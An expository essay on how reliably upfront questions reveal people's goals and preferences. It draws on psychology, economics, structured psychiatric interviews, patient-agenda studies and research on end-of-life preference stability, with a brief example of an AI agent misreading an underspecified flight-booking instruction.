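# How reliably upfront questions capture what people want

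## What counts as a reliable answer about what someone wants

Upfront questioning means asking someone about their goals, preferences or values before acting for them. Doctors do it before treating a patient, market researchers before a company designs a product, recommender systems before picking a film, and AI assistants before starting a task. These questions, called intake questions, are useful only so far as people can say what they want.

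Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys the lowest fare it can find, which is nonrefundable and has an extremely long layover. This can happen even if the agent has no wishes of its own, because the traveller left out something that mattered to them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, use a case like this to introduce an experiment on whether written instructions or past choices better guide an agent in picking between lotteries.

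A goal is an outcome someone seeks, which for the traveller is reaching Washington. A preference is a ranking of options: this traveller would rank a more expensive ticket with a short connection above the one the agent bought. A value is a standard for judging goals and options, such as thrift, which may be why the traveller asked for the "cheapest" ticket. Economists call what a person says they want a stated preference, and what their choices imply they want a revealed preference. The traveller's instruction to the agent is a stated preference. If their past bookings show that they always pay extra to avoid a night in an airport, their revealed preference is different. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out a person's preferences, through questions, ratings or choices.

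In everyday speech, a reliable answer is one that other people can safely act on. Researchers use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean how consistently a question gets the same answer on different occasions or from different interviewers. Validity is how well an answer matches what the question is meant to measure, which here is what the person wants. If the traveller said "the cheapest" every week for a year, that answer would be perfectly reliable in the narrow sense but not very valid.

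### Three tests

Researchers have to check answers indirectly, because nobody can directly observe what a person wants. They can ask the question again and see whether the person gives the same answer, check whether the answer predicts what the person later chooses, or act on the answer and find out whether the person endorses the result.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. "The cheapest" passes the repeat test, but it predicts the traveller's bookings badly, and the traveller probably won't endorse the layover. A smoker may say "I want to quit" for years while continuing to smoke, so the answer predicts behaviour badly, but the same smoker might be very glad to have quit. The results can differ because one test compares the answer with another answer, one with a choice, and one with a later judgement, and any of these can also be wrong about what the person wants.

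Endorsement may not settle what someone wants, even though it comes last and the person has seen the result, because people's judgements can change without their noticing. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Writers who believed they had freely agreed to this shifted towards the position in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one. Someone who endorses a result may therefore be reporting a want that the result produced.

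### Kappa, and the ceiling on prediction

The repeat test needs some arithmetic, because two answers can agree by luck. Kappa is the usual correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was. Suppose two interviewers see the same 100 patients, each diagnose depression in 10, and agree on 90. If they had each diagnosed patients at random at that rate, both would have diagnosed 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would have diagnosed 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is much lower than 90% because 85 of the 90 agreements are about patients neither interviewer diagnosed. They agreed on only five diagnoses, and each diagnosed five patients whom the other did not. If each had diagnosed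 half the patients, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

How consistently someone answers a repeated question also limits how well anyone can predict their answers. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a two-option question 90% of the time and slips at random otherwise, with each slip independent of the others. When asked twice, they give the same answer 82% of the time, either by giving their usual answer twice (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or by slipping twice (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). However much a predictor knows about the person, it can do no better than always naming the usual answer, which is right 90% of the time.

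A good predictor can match someone's answers more often than the person matches their own, because either of the person's two answers can be a slip, while a prediction is compared with only one. Similarly, if a stated answer and a later choice each reflect what the person wants 90% of the time, they will match in only 82% of cases, so an intake question that agrees with 80% of later choices may have very little wrong with it.

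People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) showed Americans pairs of completed life stories, which differed in income, length of life, work and family, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Four weeks later, some respondents saw one of their pairs again and chose the same story 74% of the time. Each story was about equally likely to be picked, so chance agreement is about 50% and the kappa is roughly 0.48. People behaved as if they answered at random about 30% of the time. Half of those random answers would match their usual choice anyway, so about 15% of all answers would differ from it, and even someone who always predicted the usual choice would be right only about 85% of the time.

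A score that is mediocre against 100% can be close to the highest achievable, because people differ in what they like. When GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, reasoned first and then chose between the same stories, it matched a given respondent about 68% of the time, based on the correlation Abdel Haq and colleagues report. Two different people matched each other 61% of the time. On average, 71% of answers went to the more popular story, so someone who knew the majority's taste perfectly but nothing about the individual would score about 71%. The model was therefore close to the most it could achieve without personal information.

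All this assumes that errors are independent, and this can be wrong in several ways. A respondent who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes the ceiling look higher than it is. A respondent whose tastes changed during the four weeks counts as noisy even though both answers were right. Some errors also have predictable causes. If people answer differently when hungry, a predictor with data on who is hungry can exceed a ceiling calculated as if errors were random.

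### Why people say one thing and choose another

Noise alone would produce some mismatch between words and choices. Three explanations go further and say where a systematic gap comes from.

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people have much access to their own reasons. In their best-known study, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked why. When interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave the target word, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers by saying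 that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for reasons mostly give a plausible theory of why someone would choose as they did.

They acknowledged that they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, so the studies show that such errors happen but provide little evidence of how common they are. They also reported that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper could accurately report comparing the stockings for quality without knowing that position had biased the comparison.

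The distinction matters for intake questions, which mostly ask people what they care about and how much, and seldom about hidden influences. People are much better at reporting what they care about than what influenced them without their knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation for a participant was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered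 the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people were simply inferring their weights from watching their own choices. They showed other participants all of a person's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers were less accurate than the choosers, which suggests that the choosers had some introspective knowledge of their weights. The choosers were also more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. The result seriously challenges the strong reading of Nisbett and Wilson. However, it does not carry over fully to upfront questions, because the participants had just made a hundred choices of the kind they were describing, and a patient or a new customer may have made none.

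Limited introspection assumes that there is a want inside the person which they fail to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic questioned whether it is always there. In 1995 Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, argued that people often build a preference while answering, and that the form of the question supplies some of the materials. His main evidence is the preference reversal. In a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers bets like these, with chips worth 25 cents:

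- an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24
- a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5

A long-shot bet and a safer bet are each worth nine chips on average. When people chose between them, they split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

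Slovic's explanation is that when people are asked for a price, they start from the sums of money and adjust too little for the odds. When he and his colleagues replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as dinners and cinema passes, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The general effect doesn't depend on money, though. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Slovic and his colleagues used those numbers to infer which programme each person would choose, and only 4% of the inferred choices were for the one that saved more lives.

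The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Other economists did eventually make reversals disappear, in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that few intake interviews come close to offering. If Slovic is right, the repeat test is also weaker than it looks, because people could choose the safe bet every week and still price the long shot higher every week, and each method would look dependable on its own. A stricter test would ask the question in a different form the second time. Validity also becomes hard to define, because there may be no earlier preference for the answer to match. Slovic quotes colleagues who say that in such cases survey designers should work as architects who help build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover an existing one. He limits the claim to important,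 complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as surgery, jobs and houses, which are also the choices people most want to be asked about first.

The remaining explanation is that people want different things at different times. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack to be delivered in a week, either fruit or something like a chocolate bar or crisps. A week later, the experimenters let everyone choose again. Of those who had picked fruit, between 62% and 82% switched to an unhealthy snack, depending on how hungry they were at each choice. Between 0% and 8% switched the other way, a difference too lopsided to come from random mistakes.

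Read and van Leeuwen cite Strotz (1956) and Ainslie (1975) for the general tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Phelps and Pollak proposed a small model of that tendency in 1968, and it reproduces the pattern. Suppose fruit brings 25 units of satisfaction at once and 200 later, chocolate brings 100 at once and 100 later, and the person counts anything that is not immediate at half its worth. On the day, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so the person takes the chocolate. A week ahead, none of the satisfaction from the same snacks is immediate, so it all counts at half. Fruit is then worth 112.5 and chocolate 100, and the person sincerely asks for fruit.

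People's choices also depended on when they were asked. For a snack due just after lunch, 74% asked for fruit if the experimenters approached them after lunch, and 56% if they approached them in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungry. For a late-afternoon snack, the figures were 44% and 22%. People answering intake questions are also in some particular state, and their answers will lean towards it. Read and van Leeuwen recorded both choices but not how people later judged them, so we can't tell from their data whether the people who ate the chocolate wished they had kept to the fruit.

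### When choices mislead

Watching what people do does not always show what they want, because their choices can conflict. In the snack experiment, the same people made both of the conflicting choices. Economists have long tended to trust choices over statements, since choices have consequences and statements often have few. People also tend to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands, which economists call hypothetical bias.

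*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. It lists five warning signs that the two differ: the person chose passively, the decision was complex, the person had little experience with it, someone was marketing an option, or the costs and benefits came at different times.

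The most striking numbers come from passive choices. At four American companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months when they had to sign up for it. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. Inattention and procrastination are far more likely explanations for the difference than a change in what most employees wanted. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Their stated preference fails the prediction test badly, but a sincere intention would also fail it if people kept putting it off.

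Weak self-control can also make behaviour a poor guide to what people want. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried in the past year and stopped for at least a day before starting again. Like smoking, those attempts are behaviour, and they match what smokers said they wanted. Clicks on a social media feed are a poor guide for much the same reason.

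A choice also shows only how someone ranks the options they had. Someone who takes a dangerous job may care little about the danger, or may have had no other offer. Abdel Haq and colleagues point out problems with how economists infer the value of a longer life from the extra pay in hazardous jobs. The workers are unusual, their jobs differ in many other ways, and the method assumes that they can weigh small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. Researchers can instead ask about options nobody has offered yet, or ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses they mean to eat.

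Beshears and colleagues think self-reports deserve some weight as evidence, though they don't take them at face value. They also look to choices people make after long experience and choices people have to make actively. One company they describe gave new employees 30 days to say whether they wanted to join the savings plan, with no default. About 95% answered, some after repeated reminders. Enrolment was between the rates under the two default systems, slightly closer to the rate under automatic enrolment. In that case, an upfront question probably came closer to what the employees wanted than their behaviour under either default did.

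## Structured interviews in medicine

Psychiatrists have been trying to make their intake questions more reliable for half a century, since they discovered how badly they disagreed about diagnoses. In the 1970s, a joint project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. The profession responded with manuals that define each disorder by a checklist of criteria, as Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues recount in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (2026). Researchers also wrote structured interviews so that every patient would get the same questions.

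Psychiatric interviewers, like anyone asking about goals, depend on what people say about states of mind that nobody else can see, although their aim is a diagnosis rather than a preference.

### How the SCID works

The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID) follows the criteria in the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis. The clinicians' version usually takes 45 to 90 minutes. For each criterion, the interviewer asks a set question, adds follow-up questions until the answer is clear, and rates the criterion as met or not met. Under the skip rules, the interviewer stops asking about a disorder as soon as the patient can no longer qualify for the diagnosis.

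In simplified form, the questions about current depression go like this:

1. "In the past month, have you felt down for most of the day, nearly every day?" If the patient says yes, the interviewer asks what it was like and whether it lasted two weeks.
2. "Did you lose interest in things you usually enjoy?" If yes, the interviewer again asks how often and for how long.
3. If the patient meets neither criterion, the interviewer skips the rest of the list. Otherwise, the interviewer asks about seven more symptoms during the worst two weeks, such as changes in sleep, appetite and concentration.
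4. If the patient meets fewer than five of the nine criteria, the interviewer moves on. Otherwise, the interviewer asks how the symptoms affected work and home life, and whether a drug or a physical illness could explain them.

In the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), the interviewer rates whether the patient meets each criterion, and that rating may differ from the patient's first answer. A patient who says yes to the first question but then describes only two bad evenings does not meet the criterion. This is why the SCID needs a clinically trained interviewer and why researchers call it semi-structured.

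Skip rules save a lot of time, but one wrong rating early on can make the interviewer skip questions that would have revealed other symptoms. If a patient denies both low mood and loss of interest, the interviewer won't ask the other questions about depression, however badly the patient is sleeping.

### Why agreement falls on retest

Researchers measure agreement by having two clinicians rate the same interview or by interviewing the patient again some days later. Shabani, Masoumian and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders*, did both in a study of 245 psychiatric patients in Tehran. One interviewer asked the questions while another listened, and each made their own diagnoses. After seven to ten days, one of the interviewers interviewed 113 of the patients again.

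| Disorder | Two raters, one interview | Second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Bipolar disorders | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Depressive disorders | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Substance-related disorders | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | 0.95 | 0.77 |

These figures are phi coefficients, which are correlations between two sets of yes-or-no judgements. Phi equals kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, when both sets contain the same number of diagnoses, and is somewhat higher otherwise.

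Other studies found a smaller drop. In *Clinical validity and intrarater and test-retest reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview* (2019), 12 psychiatrists and psychologists took turns as interviewer and observer with 180 people. Kappa was above 0.70 for most diagnoses when they rated the same interview, and lower but still adequate when a second clinician interviewed the person again. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* (Nishida, Murayama and colleagues, 2026) cites retest kappas of at least 0.75 for major depression, bipolar disorder and psychotic disorders on the current SCID. The Tehran figure for depression was much lower, so a single retest figure is not a fixed property of the interview.

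Agreement also drops when more specialised interviews are repeated. *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* compared diagnoses made straight after an interview with diagnoses made from its audio recording. For sexual interest and arousal disorder, a common condition, the two diagnoses differed for 5 of 99 women (kappa 0.89). When the women had a second interview, the diagnosis changed for 15 of 100 (kappa 0.69).

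Two people who rate the same interview hear the same words, so they can disagree only about how to score them. If the interviewer forgets a probe or wrongly skips a section, both raters miss the same information. In a second interview, the patient may describe the same month differently, remember another episode, or have learned that a "yes" brings more questions. A different interviewer may also probe harder.

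Some of the change is probably real. Shabani and colleagues' hospital patients had their first interview during their first week on the ward, and a week or more of treatment may have helped some of them. But recovery can't explain changes in lifetime diagnoses, which record whether someone has ever had a disorder. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports that, of 60 people, three qualified for a past or present episode of major depression at the first interview but not at the second, and three did the reverse. Agreement between the two interviews (kappa) was 0.77 for major depression but only 0.55 for anxiety disorders as a group, so people's accounts of their past changed even though a computer guided the questions.

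The retest figure is more useful to anyone designing intake questions. High agreement between two raters shows that the scoring rules are clear, but not that the person would give the same account next week.

### Structured and ordinary interviews

In daily practice, clinicians often ask whatever seems relevant, in whatever order suits the conversation. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports a test of how well this works. Two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient in their usual way, on different occasions, and applied the new DSM-5 criteria. According to Boberg and colleagues, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety.

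The clinicians had explicit criteria, so shared definitions were not enough. Boberg and colleagues also point out that the standard for success has dropped. In the 1970s, leading researchers called a kappa satisfactory only above 0.7, while the team behind the recent trials described 0.40 to 0.59 as "good".

Clinicians also disagree when they have identical information, so differences in questioning are only part of the problem. In 2025, Boberg and colleagues sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases and picked diagnoses from a list of 30. Two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle many raters. Experienced doctors did no better than new ones.

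The doctors disagreed mainly about particular disorders. For the bipolar case, 94% gave the diagnosis the researchers had settled on in advance, but only 37% to 54% did for the three schizophrenia cases. The Tehran interviewers agreed far more often, probably in part because they had to rate each criterion before naming a disorder. The comparison is rough, though, since they also shared a hospital system and judged each disorder separately.

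In *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia*, Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues (2023) pooled 13 studies of adults with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder in which clinicians' own diagnoses could be compared with standardised ones. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.41, and individual results ranged from 0.12 to 0.66. The researchers chose these two disorders because psychiatrists broadly agree on what they are, so they expected agreement on other disorders to be lower. Some of the standardised tools were short self-completed questionnaires about bipolar symptoms alone, which may have lowered the average.

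Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, but there is some evidence that ordinary interviews miss diagnoses. *Implementing the semi-structured interview Kiddie-SADS-PL* (Lauth, Levy and colleagues, 2008) compared 248 admissions to Iceland's only adolescent psychiatric ward with the next 85, after the ward had added a structured interview to its usual assessment. The average number of diagnoses per patient rose from 2.4 to 3.4. Staff recorded depressive disorders in 58% of patients, up from 32%, and separation anxiety in 15%, up from under 2%.

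The most telling change was in recorded suicidal thoughts, which rose from 33.5% to 52.9%, while recorded suicide attempts and self-harm barely changed, at 38% before and 40% after. Relatives or doctors can usually see evidence of an attempt, but they may not learn of suicidal thoughts until someone asks the patient. The steady rate of attempts also makes it less likely that the later patients were more ill. However, the study compared two periods without random assignment, and its first author conducted all the structured interviews.

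An interview that produces more diagnoses is not necessarily more accurate. Shabani and colleagues compared SCID diagnoses with those of hospital psychiatrists, who also had the patients' histories and had spoken to family members where possible. Agreement (kappa) was 0.90 for psychotic disorders but 0.34 for anxiety disorders. The psychiatrists had diagnosed anxiety disorders in only 19 of the 245 patients. The published accuracy rates imply that the SCID interviewers diagnosed them in 18 of those 19 and in about 50 other patients.

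The psychiatrists may have stopped looking once they found a more serious illness, or the SCID interviewers may have treated ordinary worry as a disorder, but it's impossible to tell which from this study. The two SCID interviewers agreed almost perfectly about anxiety (0.92), so interviewers can apply the same questions very consistently and still disagree with a fuller assessment.

### What patients want from a visit

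Diagnostic interviews are designed to answer the clinician's question. Patients also bring their own concerns, which researchers call the patient's agenda. "What can I do for you today?" is about as close as most doctors come to asking about goals at intake. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* reports that American patients bring about three concerns to a primary care visit on average, but a typical opening question draws out only one.

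Doctors often don't ask patients what they want to discuss, or interrupt before they finish answering. Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, analysed recordings of 112 visits in and around the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Clinicians asked for the patient's agenda in 40 visits (36%). The rate was 49% in primary care and 20% in specialist clinics. In 27 of those 40 visits, the clinician interrupted the patient's answer, after a median of 11 seconds.

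Singh Ospina and colleagues compared this with a 1984 study by Beckman and Frankel, which found that doctors at one primary care practice interrupted patients in 69% of visits, after 18 seconds on average. The two times are not strictly comparable because one is a median and the other is a mean, which a few long statements can raise considerably.

The 11-second figure also needs qualifying. Uninterrupted patients finished in a median of 6 seconds, probably because many only said that they had no concerns. An interruption could be any remark that left the patient's statement incomplete, including a request to say more about a pain. The recordings came from trials of aids for specific treatment decisions, so some doctors may have thought they already knew why the patient was there. Even so, 59% of the interruptions were closed questions of the kind used in structured interviews, and even a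 useful question about one symptom can keep the doctor from hearing about another if it is asked too early.

*Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) tested whether asking patients one more question would help, and whether its wording mattered. The study recruited 20 family doctors and 224 patients with acute complaints in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania. Before the visit, patients wrote down everything they wanted to discuss. Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. The doctor was then randomly assigned one of two questions to ask after a patient had described the main problem: "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else" instead of "anything else".

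Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something else" and 53% to "anything else". Compared with usual visits, the "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, meaning those that patients had listed but the visit did not cover. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of "anything" from no effect. Neither question made visits longer. The researchers suggest that "any" nudges people towards no because English speakers mostly use it in negative sentences, such as "I don't have any pain".

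This resembles Slovic's finding that the form of a question shapes the preference people report, except that these patients had written down their concerns before anyone asked the question. Those who said no to "anything else" often already wanted something they didn't mention, so an interviewer who took their answer at face value would often have been wrong.

A later British study did not find the same effect. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues randomly assigned 21 general practitioners to ask about "any other concerns", to ask about "some other concerns", or to consult as usual. The wording made no apparent difference to how many concerns the 320 patients raised.

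However, there was little room for improvement, since only nine of the 252 patients with complete questionnaires said they had left without raising everything they had planned to. Patients had planned to raise 1.67 concerns on average, and in the ordinary consultations about half brought up further issues without being asked. "Are there some other concerns?" is also less natural English than "Is there something else?", which may have made it less effective.

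The study was a small pilot for a larger one, and Leydon and colleagues suggest that when doctors ask may matter more than which word they use. The American result is strong enough to make "something else" a sensible default, since using it takes no extra effort. But an effect of that size may appear only where patients would otherwise leave many concerns unmentioned.

The lists are a better record of what patients wanted than the doctors' impressions. But neither team asked patients to list their concerns on two occasions, so nobody knows how similar a patient's list would have been a day earlier.

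### From symptoms to goals

Some of the SCID's methods would transfer easily to questions about goals. An interviewer can ask everyone the same things, probe a vague answer until it is clear, and write down a judgement on each point before reaching a conclusion. The skip rules are harder to copy because they depend on the manual's definition of depression, which rules out the diagnosis for a patient without either core symptom. No manual defines goals in this way or specifies which questions an interviewer can safely skip. A traveller who doesn't mind a high fare, for example, may still care a great deal about refunds.

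Clinicians can also overrule a patient's own account. People with mania or psychosis may not recognise that they are ill, but a psychiatrist can use agreed criteria to diagnose them even if they deny it. An interviewer asking what someone wants has no comparable criteria for deciding that the person's real goal differs from the stated one.

A fixed list also influences what interviewers find. After the Icelandic ward introduced its structured interview, clinicians gave far fewer diagnoses labelled "other" or "unspecified". Their diagnoses may have become more precise, but clinicians using detailed categories can also fit unusual cases into the nearest one. Rocha Neto and colleagues suggest that a clinician talking freely may learn relevant facts that the set questions miss, but may also bring in personal biases. When interviewers ask about goals, an unusual answer may matter most, so a fixed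 list needs an open question alongside it.

An open question helps only if the interviewer then works from what the patient said. *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result* examines a British trial of a new kind of review for patients with several long-term illnesses. In 99% of reviews, nurses asked patients which health problems mattered most to them, but observers often saw the nurses rewrite the answers in more medical terms. One doctor complained that patients wanted to talk about a bad cold or a dead cat instead of their diabetes. *What to take up from the patient's talk*, a study of psychiatric intake interviews, describes a similar problem in conversation. When patients talked about their own experience, clinicians responded with routine questions that turned the subject back to symptoms and facts.

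Letting patients write their own answers before the visit avoids part of this problem, but many don't do it. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* reports on an online form that asked British patients about their concerns before they saw a general practitioner. In the first practice, 15% of patients who were sent a text message filled in the form. After the researchers revised it, 50% did so in the third practice. The form worked best for people who were comfortable with technology and had worries they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Those patients found their doctor better prepared.

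## Asking patients in advance about end-of-life care

Advance care planning is the process of asking patients about their wishes for the end of life, discussing those wishes with family and recording them. The answers need to last, because months or years may pass between the question and the decision. A patient who fills in a form before seeing a general practitioner can correct it during the appointment, but a patient who records end-of-life wishes may be unconscious by the time a doctor reads them.

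### What people put on record

An advance directive, the written part of this process, is a legal document about the treatments a person would want or refuse near death, and it takes effect only when the person can no longer decide (*Upstreaming and Normalizing Advance Care Planning Conversations*). The two usual American documents are a living will, which states the person's treatment preferences, and a durable power of attorney for health care, which names someone to decide on the person's behalf (Carr and Luth, 2017, *Advance Care Planning*).

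*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) asked older couples three questions that often appear on Swiss forms for end-of-life care. Would you want resuscitation if your heart or breathing stopped in your present state of health? Would you forgo all life-prolonging measures if a stroke or accident left you unable to make decisions and doctors thought you were unlikely to regain that ability? Would you accept reduced awareness if an illness caused unbearable pain or other severe symptoms?

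Doctors can ask more open-ended questions in person. *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning* (Sudore and Fried, 2010) suggests starting with a serious illness the patient has seen or lived through. The doctor then asks what the patient would hope for and worry about in that situation, and whether any way of living would seem worse than death.

According to Sudore and Fried, up to 76% of patients cannot take part in some or all of their end-of-life decisions. Doctors then look for a directive and turn to a surrogate, either the person the patient named or the next of kin. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes the American rule of "substituted judgment", under which the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made.

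A written record of a patient's wishes can fail even if those wishes never change. *A Revised Approach to Advance Personal Planning* summarises a 2021 critique by the doctors Morrison, Meier and Arnold, who pointed out that staff may be unable to get a directive when they need it, or may find it too broad or too specific to apply. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

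### How often seriously ill patients change their answers

The fullest recent evidence on whether patients' answers last is *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a systematic review of 25 studies with 5,711 patients. The researchers included studies that measured the goals or preferences of seriously ill adults at least twice and reported the share that changed. They searched for work in English published between January 2014 and September 2024, and excluded studies of the general population and of acute illness.

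Ten of the studies measured goals, such as living longer or reducing pain. Ten measured preferences about life-sustaining treatments such as resuscitation and ventilation, four covered where patients wanted to die, and one covered both goals and treatments. Thirteen studies were American, and 13 dealt mainly with cancer.

In 10 of the 25 studies, at least half the patients changed their answer. In the other studies, most patients did not change. The proportion was the same among the studies that the researchers rated as good quality (6 of 15).

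Murali and colleagues counted patients as unstable if they changed their preferences even once, and used the highest rate of instability when a study reported several. Both choices raise the overall rate. A few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which lowers it.

When researchers count any change in a patient's answers, the result depends heavily on how many times they ask, which ranged from two to seven in these studies. A patient whose wishes stay the same, but who gives the wrong yes-or-no answer at random one time in ten, will seem to change their mind 18% of the time when asked twice and 52% of the time when asked seven times (1 − 0.9⁷ − 0.1⁷).

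In the 15 good studies, each extra assessment went with 7 percentage points more patients with unstable wishes (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). That makes 35 points between two assessments and seven, close to the 34 that random slips alone would add. Real changes of mind would also accumulate, so this doesn't prove that the changes were slips. But the length of follow-up made no apparent difference, and longer studies should have found more change if wishes mostly drifted over time. Murali and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because it includes only 15 studies.

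Some of the changes had clear causes. Patients with cancer in Singapore were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home if they had recently been in hospital. Patients who felt hopeless were more likely to move from wanting a longer life to wanting a better one, and patients with heart failure who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. Murali and colleagues also mention a study that asked terminally ill people about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and mood. A sincere answer can therefore become outdated within a day, even when the reasons for it are clear.

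### Why earlier reviews found stability

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, came to a more reassuring conclusion. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, they found that more than 70% of preferences were stable. Murali and colleagues say the results differ because the earlier reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

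Asking only twice hides changes. A patient who switches from ventilation to comfort care and back looks stable to a researcher who asks only at the start and end. A short interval between assessments is a weaker explanation. In Murali and colleagues' analysis, each extra month between assessments was associated with 5 points more instability, but the confidence interval ran from −1 to 11. Some early studies also had long intervals. NEJM Clinician describes one that asked 818 physicians in 1999, and again three years later, about treatment after severe brain damage.

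The reviews also measured stability differently, so their conclusions differ more than their findings. Auriemma and colleagues accepted either the share of patients who stayed the same or the share of individual preferences that did. A patient who answers questions about ten treatments and changes one answer has preferences that are 90% stable, but counts as unstable under the later review's definition. The main thresholds differ too. If 40% of the patients in a study changed their minds, the study would meet neither Auriemma and colleagues' 70% threshold for stability nor Murali and colleagues' 50% threshold for instability.

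Words such as "stable" are so loose that reviewers can describe the same study in opposite ways. Murali and colleagues cite a Canadian study of heart failure as an example of little change, because fewer than a quarter of patients changed their goals. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that preferences shift considerably.

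Differences between their patients don't easily explain why the two reviews disagree. Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were more stable among seriously ill people than among older people without serious illness, so the later review, which covered only the seriously ill, should have found more stability. The earlier review also found more stability among people who had already done some advance care planning. But the trials in the later review found no sign that planning sessions made preferences more stable, so it may be that people with settled views are more willing to plan.

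### Six years in the Netherlands

Some of the most stable answers on record come from people who had chosen to write a directive. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed 5,726 Dutch people with directives. Most belonged to a right-to-die association, whose forms include refusals of treatment and advance requests for euthanasia. The others belonged to a Christian patients' association, whose "wish-to-live statement" rules out both futile treatment and any act meant to end life. Dutch law requires doctors to follow a directive, although they can still judge a treatment futile.

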